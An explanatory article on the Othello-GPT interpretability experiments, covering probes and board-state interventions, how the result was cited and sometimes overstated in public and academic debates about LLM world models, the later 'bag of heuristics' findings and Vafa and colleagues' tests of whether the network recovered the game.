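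An edit that adds a single direction is much less likely to succeed by accident. Li and colleagues also tested which squares affect the network's choice of move. They took its top move in a position, changed its internal record of each square in turn, and measured how far the probability of that move fell. In the network trained on synthetic games, almost all the large drops came from squares that the rules require for the move to be legal. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the edits merely disrupted the network. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if good play depends on more of the board.

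Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's record of which discs the latest move turned over. Linear probes can read this record. After the moves E3 and D3, for example, the disc turned over is D4. Removing the record that a disc has just turned over should make the network predict as if the disc still had its old colour. It largely did, with average errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49. This links the network's representation of the board to an event in the game that should have changed it, although the effect is weaker than that of editing the square's owner directly.

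The intervention test can also fail, which makes its successes more informative. Hazineh and colleagues trained some versions with a single layer. The smallest chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read roughly 90% of the squares in these networks, but editing the board did not change the predictions in the expected way. In their eight-layer version, edits worked in the middle layers but had no effect in the last two, even though the probes there were close to their most accurate. So a network can contain a readable board that it doesn't use. The failure in the last two layers is less surprising, because little computation remains at that point to turn an altered board into different moves.

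Othello-GPT also reverses some edits. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of the disc on C4 at one layer, but the next layer restored it. The change held only after they repeated it at later layers, which seem able to work out the original colour from information the edit left alone. Nanda found that his edits were also incomplete, since newly legal moves tended to get less probability than moves that had been legal all along. Counting errors among the top *N* moves does not reveal this difference. Both findings suggest that the predictions draw on more than the representation the researchers changed.

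The evidence that fits least well with the network normally using its board representation comes from late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's top moves were exactly the legal ones. If the network works out its moves from the board, the board should be readable at an earlier layer than the moves. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. The pattern remained when the team required the probes to read only 90% of the squares correctly, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Near the end, most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may be able to predict legal moves from a record of the empty squares and a few facts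 about their surroundings. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits to the board representation worked best early in the game, and suggest that late in the game the network might rely only on surface statistics.

That suggestion probably goes too far. When Nanda and colleagues edited positions after move 30, average errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They propose that the network has several ways to find a legal move, or that it makes a quick estimate in its early layers and later refines it using the board. Either way, a successful edit shows that the board can control the prediction, but not that the network needed the board to make it. The opening moves are also a poor test, because the network may have memorised them. The claim that the network normally uses its board is strongest between the opening and about move 30, where the board usually appears before the moves and editing it changes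 them as the rules require. In the endgame the board still influences the moves, but it is unclear how often the network needs it.

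## How the result entered academic and public argument

In January 2023, three months after the paper appeared, Kenneth Li brought the probes and interventions to a wider audience with an essay in The Gradient that presented them through a story about a crow. Within a year, people were citing Othello-GPT as evidence that chatbots understand the world, which Li and his co-authors had not claimed.

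### The crow on the windowsill

In a thought experiment, two friends play Othello near an open window, silent except for calling out their moves. A crow outside can hear them but cannot see the board. After many games it starts calling out moves of its own, nearly all of them legal. Its calls alone can't show whether it is following the position or has only picked up patterns in what it heard, such as which openings are common and that the corner squares come up late.

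Then one of the friends cleans the windowsill and finds two kinds of birdseed in a grid that looks like their last game. During the next game, the crow nudges a seed to match the latest move and looks over the grid before calling its own move. The other friend distracts it and rearranges some of the seeds. When the crow looks back, it calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

The seeds correspond to the board that the probes read from the activations, and the prank corresponds to the intervention. Li credits the parable to Martin Wattenberg, one of his co-authors. It conveys the logic of the experiments well, but it makes finding the board look easier than it was. The seeds visibly form a board, whereas the researchers found one in Othello-GPT's activations only by training probes on the correct boards. People could therefore suspect that the probes had computed the board instead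 of reading it from the activations.

Li claims fairly little for the crow, only that it has a representation of the game that people can interpret and control. He lists things it may be missing, including what makes a good move and that winning makes people happy, and he declines to say whether it "understands" what it hears or is "intelligent". But he then calls the crow "a large language model", a phrase that already contains much of the later confusion about which systems the result concerns. Othello-GPT had thousands of times fewer parameters than GPT-3 and had never processed a sentence of English.

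Li's essay ends more cautiously. He and his co-authors knew in advance the rules of Othello and that the board sums up what matters in the move list for predicting the next move. Li writes that for "real LLMs" (large language models), people know at best a small fraction of the world model behind the text.

### Early readers

By the end of January, a summary of the paper had appeared on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning, under the title *Large language models learn to represent the world*. Despite the title, the summary begins by describing "a small GPT model". It also mentions that the linear probes failed. The writer, who claims no expertise in interpreting neural networks, is unsure whether the findings justify talk of a world model.

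The writer also raises an objection and admits to having no answer to it. In most positions, the list of legal moves reveals much of the board. A probe can therefore partly reconstruct the board from any network that can work out the legal moves, even if the network has no separate record of the board. The interventions would then also be weaker evidence of such a record. Changing the activations until the probe outputs a new board might only change the network's list of legal moves, and the network would then predict the moves on the new list.

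The objection that the probes were reconstructing the board from the legal moves was a good one in January 2023, and more specific than most of what public sceptics were saying. Later results answer much of it. The network would have to compute the legal moves before the board for the objection to hold, but Nanda and colleagues found that it usually computed the board first until about move 30, so the objection keeps some force only later in the game.

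The post also mistakenly suggests that the championship network made more illegal moves because it was too small to learn both legality and good strategy. A likelier cause is that it trained on far fewer games, about 140,000. The writer later acknowledged the mistake but never edited the post. In the forum's review of 2023, the writer described the paper as good evidence that transformers, "even quite small ones", can build internal models that go beyond pushing symbols around. The experiments support that claim, which would have been a better title.

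*Stochastic parrot or world model?*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, retells the parable of the crow, including Li's refusal to say whether the crow understands. It compares the search for an internal board to the discovery of place cells in rats, which showed that biological brains build models of their surroundings. The article warns that the leap from a game board to natural language is difficult, but concludes that if researchers confirm the results in large language models, those models may belong "somewhere between stochastic parrots and real crows". The headline is about how large language models learn, although the article makes clear by the end that the researchers studied a model trained on Othello moves.

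### An exhibit among others

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023), a survey aimed partly at policymakers, cited the result in April 2023. Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic, set out claims that he believed were fairly widely shared among the researchers developing these models, most of them at private companies. His third claim is that large language models "often appear to learn and use representations of the outside world".

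Bowman lists Othello-GPT as one of seven items, along with findings about colour words, the locations of objects in stories and the difference between facts and common misconceptions. He accurately describes it as a result about models trained on descriptions of board-game moves. He writes that current models seem to represent the world only "weakly and sporadically", but that the evidence is clearest in the largest and newest ones, so the ability should become more robust as models grow.

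Othello-GPT does not fit that pattern, because it was tiny yet kept an accurate record of nearly every square. This is probably largely because it trained on 20 million games and had nothing else to learn. The result is therefore not evidence for Bowman's prediction about size, and it supports his claim about large language models only if small networks trained on games are a good guide to them.

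Chris Olah's reaction is harder to determine. He had predicted that Othello-GPT's representation of the board would be linear, and Nanda thanks him for comments and advice on the work that found this. Olah's interpretability team at Anthropic discussed the research in *Circuits Updates* in May 2023, but those paragraphs are unsigned, so outsiders can't tell how much of them he wrote.

The team wrote that the debate over whether language models "understand" or only match statistical patterns had often been polarised and disconnected from specific ideas about how the models work. They thought the Othello research might show how studying a network's internals could make the debate more productive. They claimed that the probes provided evidence that language models trained on Othello represent the state of the board, but not that this settled the debate.

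They gave more weight to what the exchange between Li and Nanda implied about the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in their activations. They called the exchange perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the hypothesis "from a Popperian perspective". The philosopher Karl Popper held that theories gain credibility by surviving tests they could have failed. The hypothesis predicted that Othello-GPT would represent the board linearly, although the published evidence suggested otherwise, and Nanda later found such a representation.

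This was an impressive success, but the test was less risky than it sounds, because no single failure would have refuted the hypothesis. If the labels "mine" and "yours" had also failed, researchers could have kept trying others. The team also had a stake in the outcome, since it described linear representation as one of the most fundamental assumptions in its own work.

### The "nearly perfect player"

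In the 2023 Scientific American article *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, the journalist George Musser wrote that researchers were finding that systems like GPT "sometimes seem to achieve genuine understanding" of what they have learned. His first example was Othello-GPT, although Li had declined to claim genuine understanding. Musser correctly described the model as a smaller copy of GPT that Li's team had built for the study, and he explained the probes and the edits clearly.

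Musser also wrote that the network became "a nearly perfect player", and MIT News repeated the phrase in its summary of the article. The network was nearly perfect only at following the rules. It had learned from random games, so anyone playing to win should beat it easily. The mistake matters because playing well requires judging which positions are better, and a reader who believes the network can do this will credit it with much more than a record of the board.

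Li's remarks to the magazine encouraged the wider reading. He described the interventions as hacking into "the brain of these language models". He also said the network learned what it did because finding the rule behind a large number of game records is the best way to compress them. Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research took a similar idea much further in the same article, beyond anything the Othello experiments test. He speculated that if the training data are diverse enough, the only principle underlying all of them is that intelligent beings produced them, so a model can explain the data only by becoming intelligent.

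The article includes more cautious views, but they concern language models in general. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said such a system is "certainly much more than a stochastic parrot" and builds some representation of the world, though he did not think it does so quite as humans do. Melanie Mitchell said the models had challenged her views, but that she didn't know how they did what they did or whether they could do it as generally as humans.

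Other sceptics, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, were also arguing about chatbots. Marcus maintained that language models lack models of the world, and cited their errors as evidence. The two sides could easily fail to address each other's evidence, because the controlled Othello-GPT result concerned a network that hardly anyone used, while the sceptics had a growing collection of mistakes by systems whose internals almost nobody had examined.

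A later article in Scientific American dropped the distinction between Othello-GPT and large language models. It reported that Li and his colleagues had "trained an LLM from scratch" to play Othello.

### Andrew Ng's letter

The computer scientist Andrew Ng explicitly connected the result to understanding in a letter in The Batch, the newsletter of his education company, DeepLearning.AI. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Ng (2023) says that scientists have no widely accepted test of whether a system really understands anything, so the question is philosophical. With that caveat, he is comfortable saying that large language models understand the world "to some extent", because they build sufficiently complex models of it.

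His main evidence is Othello-GPT, which he calls a "compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models". He explains that the network saw only sequences of moves and that its activations appeared to contain the current position. He concludes that the network had discovered the board and the rules. This goes somewhat beyond the probe results, because researchers used the probes to read the contents of the squares and did not test for the rules.

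Ng acknowledges that the study was about Othello, but he has "little doubt" that models trained on human text build world models too. His separate reason is that a language model trained to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages, which he considers very hard to explain unless the model understands the world. His case for large language models therefore combines an experiment on the inside of a small network with an observation about how large ones behave, and he cites no measurement of the inside of a large one.

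In the letter, Ng also discusses an older argument against machine understanding. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but has a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the person gives fluent answers to questions in Chinese without understanding any of them. Searle held that a computer is in the same position. Ng gives the common reply that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't, just as he understands machine learning though no single neuron in his brain does. He adds that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, agreed with him in conversation that large language models understand the world.

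Ng used the same experiment to argue that other, much larger networks understand the world, although Li had declined to say whether the crow in his analogy understood Othello. Ng was open about his reasoning, but his sentence about a "compelling demonstration" is easy to quote without it.

### Philosophy papers and a textbook

Researchers working on Othello networks sometimes framed their own results just as broadly. In conference slides, Hazineh and colleagues asked "Do LLMs have world model representations?" and answered by training small transformers on Othello. They open their abstract with the debate over whether foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, genuinely understand the world. They then state plainly that their experiments concern "a simple transformer", so specialists are unlikely to have been misled. But someone citing the work from memory could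 easily present it as an answer to the broader question.

Philosophers have generally been more careful. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, use Othello-GPT as one of three case studies of research into how transformers compute their outputs. They first warn against relying on probes alone. If someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents the word. They therefore emphasize the interventions. They also distinguish the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues from the linear ones that Nanda and colleagues trained later.

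Millière and Buckner conclude that the Othello studies provide "tentative evidence" that transformers can acquire world models, "at least in toy domains". They point out that Othello-GPT is "not a language model properly speaking". They argue that the result would apply to large language models only if ordinary text contained enough information about the world and the pressure to predict the next token were strong enough to make a model learn it. In 2024 they saw only limited evidence that most existing models met these conditions.

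Later philosophical work has used the case for more specific purposes. Yetman used it in 2025 to argue that language models are not look-up tables, and Beckmann and Queloz made it a main example in their discussion of understanding in large language models. Freeborn drew on it in 2026 for a broader account of understanding in deep learning systems. All of these works concern a much broader class of systems than Othello-GPT. Generalizing from the example is reasonable for showing what a transformer can do, but much less so for showing what transformers usually do.

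By this time, some accounts were also getting the experiment wrong. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) call the Othello study a "landmark result" for large language models and say that Li and colleagues found that the board could be "linearly decoded" from the network's activations. Li and colleagues had reported that linear decoding worked badly. The successful linear probes came from Nanda and colleagues, whose paper Gupta and Pruthi do not cite.

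Crediting the first paper with the linear result barely affects Gupta and Pruthi's own argument that a world model is not enough for human-level understanding, since that argument does not depend on how the network stores its board. But the error distorts the history by making it seem that there was never any basis for doubting the nonlinear probes, when for some months a sceptic could reasonably suspect that they had computed the board themselves.

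In an appendix, Gupta and Pruthi quote Ng's letter as an example of the view that links world models to understanding. Their excerpt includes the phrase "compelling demonstration" and Ng's caveat about the lack of a scientific test, but it ends before he acknowledges that the study used Othello and extends the demonstration to models trained on human text.

In *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook from October 2026, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues call Othello-GPT the best-known case in favour of world models in large language models. They describe the network as a small transformer, explain the doubt about the nonlinear probes and credit Nanda and colleagues with resolving it. They also present evidence against world models and distinguish two senses of the term. In the weak sense, a model has a world model if researchers can decode the state of the world from its activations.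 In the strong sense, the world model must also be coherent, play a causal role in the output and support generalisation to new situations. They conclude that the evidence mostly shows that large language models have world models in the weak sense.

Yet when they say that large language models can sometimes have world models in the strong sense, their example is a model trained on enough random Othello games. They explain early in the book that they use "LLM" loosely, sometimes for any large transformer that processes language, code, images or other relevant data. A large transformer trained on game moves might fit that definition, but one the size of Othello-GPT would not. A student who reads only the conclusion could easily think that researchers had found a coherent world model in something like ChatGPT.

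## World models and bags of heuristics

For much of a game, Othello-GPT predicts moves using an internal record of the board. Whether that record counts as a world model depends on the definition, because definitions differ on whether it matters how the network computes the record. In 2024, researchers reported that the network seems to compute it by combining many local rules, some of them unreliable.

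### Definitions of a world model

In the original paper, Li and colleagues ask whether networks rely on "internal representations of the process that generates the sequences they see". The synthetic games are generated by choosing randomly among the legal moves on a board, and the board is the part of this process that changes from move to move. A network can therefore largely meet this standard by tracking the board, even if it doesn't contain the rule for turning over discs in any form that a researcher could identify.

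Three of the paper's authors later gave a formal definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start with a world *w* and a way of observing it, α, which produces the network's input. The first part of the network, *f*₁, turns this input into activations. The activations contain a model of the world if some simple function *g*, such as a linear probe, can recover a simplified description φ(*w*) from them:

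*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

For Othello-GPT, *w* is the game in progress, α(*w*) is the list of moves, and φ(*w*) is the contents of the 64 squares. This condition is too easy to meet on its own, so the definition adds three more. The model is "learned" if no equally simple function could compute the description directly from the input. It is "emergent" if no equally simple function could compute the description from the output, since otherwise the task would practically have required the network to produce that description. It is "causal" if its state predicts some aspect of what the network does.

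Othello-GPT seems to have a world model, in the form of an internal record of the board. Even nonlinear probes did badly on an untrained network, so a simple function cannot recover the board from the moves played. The legal next moves cannot reveal the whole board either, because late in a game a few legal moves cannot determine the colours of fifty discs. Interventions on the record show that it affects the model's predictions.

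The definition does not require the network to simulate the effects of actions, but it does require more than good performance. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a look-up table could give every next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, and they do not want to call that a model of the game.

In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas (2024) treats being a model as a matter of degree, which depends on which questions the model can answer and how much work its user has to do to get the answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is farthest from the Sun, but not where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical solar system with a crank, can show both. It can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, because its maker built their orbits into the mechanism. A full physical simulation can show this, but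 it takes far more computation and more work to set up.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say their definition covers map-like models. Othello-GPT's record of a single position is one, but the network as a whole is more like an orrery. When a move is added to the list, the network produces a record of the next position, much as turning an orrery's crank moves its model planets.

Melanie Mitchell sets a higher standard for world models. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she draws on several definitions from the research literature and takes a world model to be more than large sets of statistical associations. It must capture something causal and abstract about the world, be relevant to the system's tasks, and be efficient to use. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she accepts that Othello-GPT's record of the board is causal and relevant, but says nobody has yet shown that it is abstract or efficient.

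Her use of "causal" shifts between the two essays. In the first, a causal model captures what causes what in the world, which in Othello would include the fact that enclosing a row of discs turns them over. In the second, her evidence is that editing the network's record of the board changes its predictions, which shows that the record has effects inside the network. A network could use such a record without representing why discs change colour, so she concedes more in the second essay than the interventions establish.

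### The rule about A4

In July 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues, working in a training programme under Nanda, published an interim report on how Othello-GPT computes the board and chooses moves from it. Their best guess was that it uses a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board and are usually right, and whose effects add up to a nearly perfect answer.

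These heuristics concern who owns each disc. The model doesn't need them to work out which squares are empty. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a companion note, parts of the first layer simply make information about which tokens have appeared available at later moves.

A second companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows one neuron in layer 1 (the second of eight, counting from zero) through 50 games. The neuron carries out a rule that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" (the opponent's) if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied.

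These four squares lie in a line running in from the edge of the board. Suppose Black has just played A4, enclosing white discs on B4 and C4 against a black disc on D4. The discs on B4 and C4 turn black. White moves next, so the discs on B4, C4 and D4 are all "yours", which matches the rule. But A4 may have been legal only because it enclosed discs along the edge or on a diagonal. White's discs on B4 and C4 would then stay white, and the rule would be wrong.

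In 13 of the 50 games, playing A4 did not leave both B4 and C4 as "yours". In six of these, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. For B4, the note traces this to a neuron in the layer below, which suppresses the first neuron if the token B4 has not yet appeared. In the other seven, B4 or C4 belonged to the player about to move, and the neuron fired anyway.

The network's representation of the board took longer to settle in those seven games, but a probe read the affected squares correctly by layer 4 in every one. In two of the games, the probe already misread a square at layer 0, before this neuron could have had any effect. Lin and colleagues think that other rules outweigh the mistaken ones in later layers, but the note does not identify the neurons that make the correction.

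The A4 rule accounts for a small part of the computation even where it works. In the first position the note examines, it explains 20–25% of the shift in the model's record of C4 between layers 0 and 1. The idea that the whole board comes from many such rules is a conjecture.

Some broader evidence supports the conjecture. In layers 0 to 4, the network's record of a square often moves towards one answer and then back, as it would if rules with conflicting results were adding up. Lin and colleagues also found neurons that respond mainly to how many moves have been played. This is plainly a surface statistic, and it helps with prediction because corner squares almost never become available early in a game. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network's rare illegal moves might come from unusual positions that its rules handle badly. They had not yet checked this, but a program that followed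 the actual rules of Othello would make no illegal moves.

### Neurons that detect legal moves

In the second half of the network, which turns the board into predictions, Lin and colleagues found many neurons that detect particular patterns of discs. For example, the pattern that makes C4 legal after the moves E3 and D3 is an empty C4, a "yours" disc on D4 and a "mine" disc on E4.

There are 1,036 patterns of this kind, each a line of the opponent's discs with one's own disc at the far end. To measure how well a neuron detects them, Lin and colleagues used the F1 score,

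*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the neuron's activations that are correct and *R* is the share of the pattern's occurrences that it catches. A perfect detector scores 1. Neurons that promote a single move in layers 4 to 6 detected 75.2% of the patterns with a score above 0.99. When the team counted all neurons and lowered the threshold to 0.9, the figure rose to 90.6%. Full coverage was never likely, because the total includes 76 patterns for playing on the four central squares, which are never empty.

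Calling these detectors heuristics is a little misleading. A move is legal if and only if at least one of its patterns is present, so a complete set of accurate detectors would implement the rule for legal moves exactly, case by case. The A4 rule, by contrast, can give the wrong answer even when the network applies it correctly.

Individual detectors had small effects. When Lin and colleagues turned off pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by only 1.5% on average, with almost no effect on other moves. In the last layer, turning them off raised the probability by an average of 15%. The team's explanation is that the last layer lowers the probability of some legal moves so that all legal moves end up about equally likely, to match the training data.

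In November 2025, Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Two of them, Karvonen and Rager, had worked on the 2024 report, so this was not an independent check. For each neuron, the team trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict the neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the team replaced such neurons with their trees, the network's predictions stayed accurate. Removing the neurons reduced accuracy far more.

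Singh and colleagues also tested whether the neurons were as specific as the trees implied. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that would make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column, and turned off the neurons for one of them. The results were weaker for the 12 squares nearest the centre. For the other squares, the move lost over 99% of its probability in 7.7% of the positions with the targeted pattern, compared with 0.76% of those with the other pattern. This shows that the neurons have specific roles, but in most positions the move kept much of its probability, and the researchers conclude that they had not found all the mechanisms behind the predictions.

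The rule-like neurons were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the network chooses legal moves and the rules are exact. The earlier layers, which compute the board, seemed to spread the work over many neurons, which the decision trees fit less well. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the board comes from a bag of rules. The trees allowed at most four tests in a row, so they would miss longer rules, and they described neurons one at a time, so they would miss any rule that several neurons carry out together.

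Other work points to something more general than local rules. According to Singh and colleagues, Jim Maar found "flip" circuits in 2025 that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board and are explicitly not rule-based. An earlier case study, *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), examined a position eight moves into a game. The network computed part of the board state by combining information it had computed at earlier moves with an update for the latest one. The study covers only certain inputs and does not claim to explain the whole network.

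These findings make it less likely that a bag of independent local rules is the whole explanation. They do not refute the 2024 report, because Lin and colleagues said they could not exclude a compact algorithm working alongside the heuristics. Nobody has yet shown how much of the board each mechanism accounts for.

### Ptolemy and the orrery

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell writes that if the bag-of-heuristics conjecture is right, Othello-GPT is less like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, than like Ptolemy's epicycles. Ptolemy placed the Earth at the centre of the universe and had each planet move on a circle whose own centre moved on a larger circle. His system predicted the planets' positions fairly well, but it was complicated and wrong about how the planets move. Mitchell thinks a bag of heuristics is likewise mostly accurate but neither efficient nor abstract.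 She doubts that the network could easily adapt to a new situation such as a ten-by-ten board.

She concludes that there is not yet strong evidence that large language models develop abstract world models. For transformers trained on narrow domains like Othello, she sees some evidence of such models, but also evidence that the transformers' abilities come from large bags of heuristics. She thinks humans probably use a mix of the two as well. She guesses that people form abstract models because they have limited memory, speed and energy and live in a changing environment, and that machines may need similar constraints to do the same.

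Othello-GPT fits this last suggestion well. It is a large network for a game whose rules take a paragraph to state, and it trained on one kind of game that never changed. Lin and colleagues raise a related worry that the network may be so large for its task that it has room to store many special cases. That would make it a poor guide to language models, whose tasks strain their capacity.

Mitchell's comparison with the orrery is less convincing. By Andreas's account, an orrery is not adaptable either, since nobody can use it for a different solar system without taking it apart. A model that carried over to a larger board would be closer to a simulator. Othello-GPT also has no tokens for the extra squares, so researchers could not test it on a larger board without changing the network and training it further. Changing the rules on the ordinary board would be a fairer test.

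Her requirement of efficiency also combines how hard a model is to compute with how hard it is to use. The heuristics in the 2024 report mainly concern how the network computes its record of the board. Reading the owner of a square from that record takes only a weighted sum, so the record is very easy to use. Similarly, astronomers could look up where Mars would be despite the complexity of Ptolemy's system.

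### What eight layers can do

One commenter on the 2024 report argued that a transformer may have no better option than something like a bag of heuristics. Othello-GPT has too few layers to replay a long game one move at a time, and it can't start from the finished board it computed for the previous move.

Each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, for the current move or for earlier ones. Suppose the network finishes the board for move 20 at layer 5. When it processes move 21, it can't use that finished board until layer 6, which is too late to help finish the new board at layer 5. Whatever it uses from earlier moves must therefore be only partly worked out, such as a guess that is probably right and that later layers can correct.

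This explains why the network doesn't replay the game move by move, but it doesn't prove that unreliable local rules are the best alternative. The commenter couldn't think of a clearly better design but left open that one might exist. Another commenter considered the network's method close to the best available. Maar's flip circuits suggest one possible design, in which a network passes along changes of ownership without ever passing along a finished board.

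Another commenter questioned whether a network that looks like a bag of heuristics must lack an algorithm. People adding two numbers by hand work from right to left, carrying digits. A circuit can instead work out all the carries at once. In binary, a column receives a carry if some column to its right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one. The circuit checks each such combination separately. Someone who examined its parts might see only unrelated local checks and no step-by-step procedure, even though the circuit always adds correctly.

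The detectors for legal moves have the same structure. To check whether discs to the right of C4 make it a legal move, a network can check separately for a row of one opposing disc, a row of two, and so on, each ending in one of the player's own discs. The commenter proposed asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of checks. The ordinary rule of Othello generates all 1,036 patterns for legal moves, so it seems reasonable to call these checks an algorithm that the network runs in parallel.

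The A4 rule is harder to defend in this way because it misfired in seven of 50 games, whereas the checks in an adding circuit are never wrong. Lin and colleagues also report that it does not hold for equivalent lines elsewhere on the board, so it is not obviously an instance of a general rule. The reply therefore works well for the half of the network that chooses moves, but leaves open whether the half that computes the board follows any compact method.

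### Whether the two descriptions conflict

Public debate usually treats world models and bags of heuristics as competing explanations. *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, an essay in The Gradient on artificial general intelligence, argues that language models are more likely to be learning bags of heuristics for predicting tokens than a model of the world. A September 2025 article in Quanta Magazine draws a similar contrast and identifies robustness as the practical difference, since a system that relies on heuristics may fail after a small change that a coherent model could handle.

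For Othello-GPT the two descriptions are compatible. "World model" describes what the network's activations represent, and "bag of heuristics" describes how the network computes it. The A4 rule itself depends on an internal board, because it changes the record of who owns B4, C4 and D4. The rule's mistakes are errors in that record, which later layers can correct.

Singh and colleagues also found that the rules seem to share a single representation of the board. They trained a linear probe that read the board from the activations at the end of layer 5 with 99.4% accuracy, then removed the directions the probe used. A new probe trained on what was left did no better than chance. This is consistent with many components contributing to one representation that many others use, though it doesn't rule out nonlinear copies.

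A different kind of bag of heuristics would exclude a world model. Its rules would go directly from the list of moves to the next move, as in "F5 is often legal after these four moves", without tracking who owns which disc. The surface-statistics claim predicts rules of this kind. The interventions show that Othello-GPT does not rely only on such rules, but two findings suggest that it uses some of them. Some of its neurons track the number of moves, and in some late positions correct moves appear before a correct board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg write that the Othello model uses a variety of brittle heuristics despite having a world model, and that a network's world model can explain only part of its behaviour.

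The heuristics matter more for claims about the rules of Othello. The A4 rule makes it harder to defend Andrew Ng's claim that the network had discovered those rules. A network that represents nearly every board correctly may still lack a general rule for flipping discs. The heuristics it uses instead may work well in random games like those it trained on but fail in positions that such games seldom produce. The internal board is therefore a world model under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, which concerns what the network represents and uses. Mitchell's definition also requires abstraction, and nobody has shown that the internal board meets it.

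## Tests of whether the network recovered the game

Othello-GPT almost always predicts a legal move, and probes can read nearly the whole board from its activations, but it could still have failed to learn how each move changes the position. A large collection of local rules might predict single moves correctly but fail over a longer stretch of play, or treat the same position differently depending on the moves that led to it. Since 2024, researchers have looked for such failures, mostly without probes.

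### Legal moves and the whole game

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, treat a game as a finite set of positions linked by moves. Let *W*(*q*) be the set of all legal continuations from a position *q*, whatever their length. Let *M*(*s*) be the set of continuations that a network accepts after a list of moves *s*, meaning that it gives every move in the continuation a probability above a small threshold, here 1%. The network has recovered the game if

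*M*(*s*) = *W*(*q*)

for every position *q* and every list *s* that leads to it. On this conception, having a world model is a matter of producing the right set of games. A network could qualify without containing anything that a probe could read as a board.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the game if it accepts exactly the legal next moves in every position. But a network can be nearly right about next moves without having nearly recovered the game. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with room left is a legal move. If the columns were 1,000 squares high, a predictor that ignores the board and gives each column a probability of one seventh at every turn would still predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

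A network is less likely to produce legal moves in Othello without having recovered the game, because legal moves are hard to find by chance. A milder form of the problem remains because different positions can allow the same next moves. If Black opens with E3, White can reply with D3, F3 or F5. If Black opens with F4 instead, the board is different but White has the same three replies, so a test of White's first reply could not reveal whether a network had confused the two openings. If White then plays D3, Black has the same five moves in both games. If White plays F3 instead, Black can play F4 in the first game but not in the second, where F4 is already occupied.

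The network's top choice is also more reliable than the rest of its prediction. According to *From States to Dynamics*, the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The paper also detects illegal moves, without labelled examples, by measuring how far the activations shift between successive moves. This detector ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore respond to illegal moves, but they often shift by similar amounts after legal ones.

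### Same position, same future

The move lists "E3, F3, F4" and "F4, F3, E3" lead to the same position, in which White can play D3 or F5. Any continuation that is legal after one list is therefore legal after the other. Vafa and colleagues use a measure they call compression to test whether a network's predictions are consistent with this. For two lists that lead to the same position, they sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after one list and check whether it also accepts them after the other. A single mismatch gives that pair of lists a score of 0.

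Compression alone would be too easy, because the Connect-4 predictor treats all lists alike and would score perfectly. A second measure, distinction, takes two different positions, *q*₁ and *q*₂, and looks at the continuations that tell them apart. Let *B*ᵂ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from *q*₁ but not from *q*₂. For the openings E3 and F4, it includes the continuation F3, F4. Let *B*ᴹ be the corresponding set for the network, after lists *s*₁ and *s*₂ that lead to the two positions. Then

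recall = |*B*ᵂ ∩ (*M*(*s*₁) ∖ *M*(*s*₂))| / |*B*ᵂ|

precision = |*B*ᴹ ∩ (*W*(*q*₁) ∖ *W*(*q*₂))| / |*B*ᴹ|

Recall is the share of real differences between two positions that show up in the network's predictions, and precision is the share of differences in its predictions that are real. The Connect-4 predictor has a recall of 0 for every pair of positions.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to both of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained, and to transformers that they had trained themselves on taxi routes in Manhattan:

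| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on synthetic games comes close to a perfect score, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that it recovers the true world model. That score is stronger evidence than the network's legal next moves, because the continuations run to the end of the game. The starting positions are less varied. At least two of 1,000 random games reached each one, so most must come from the opening.

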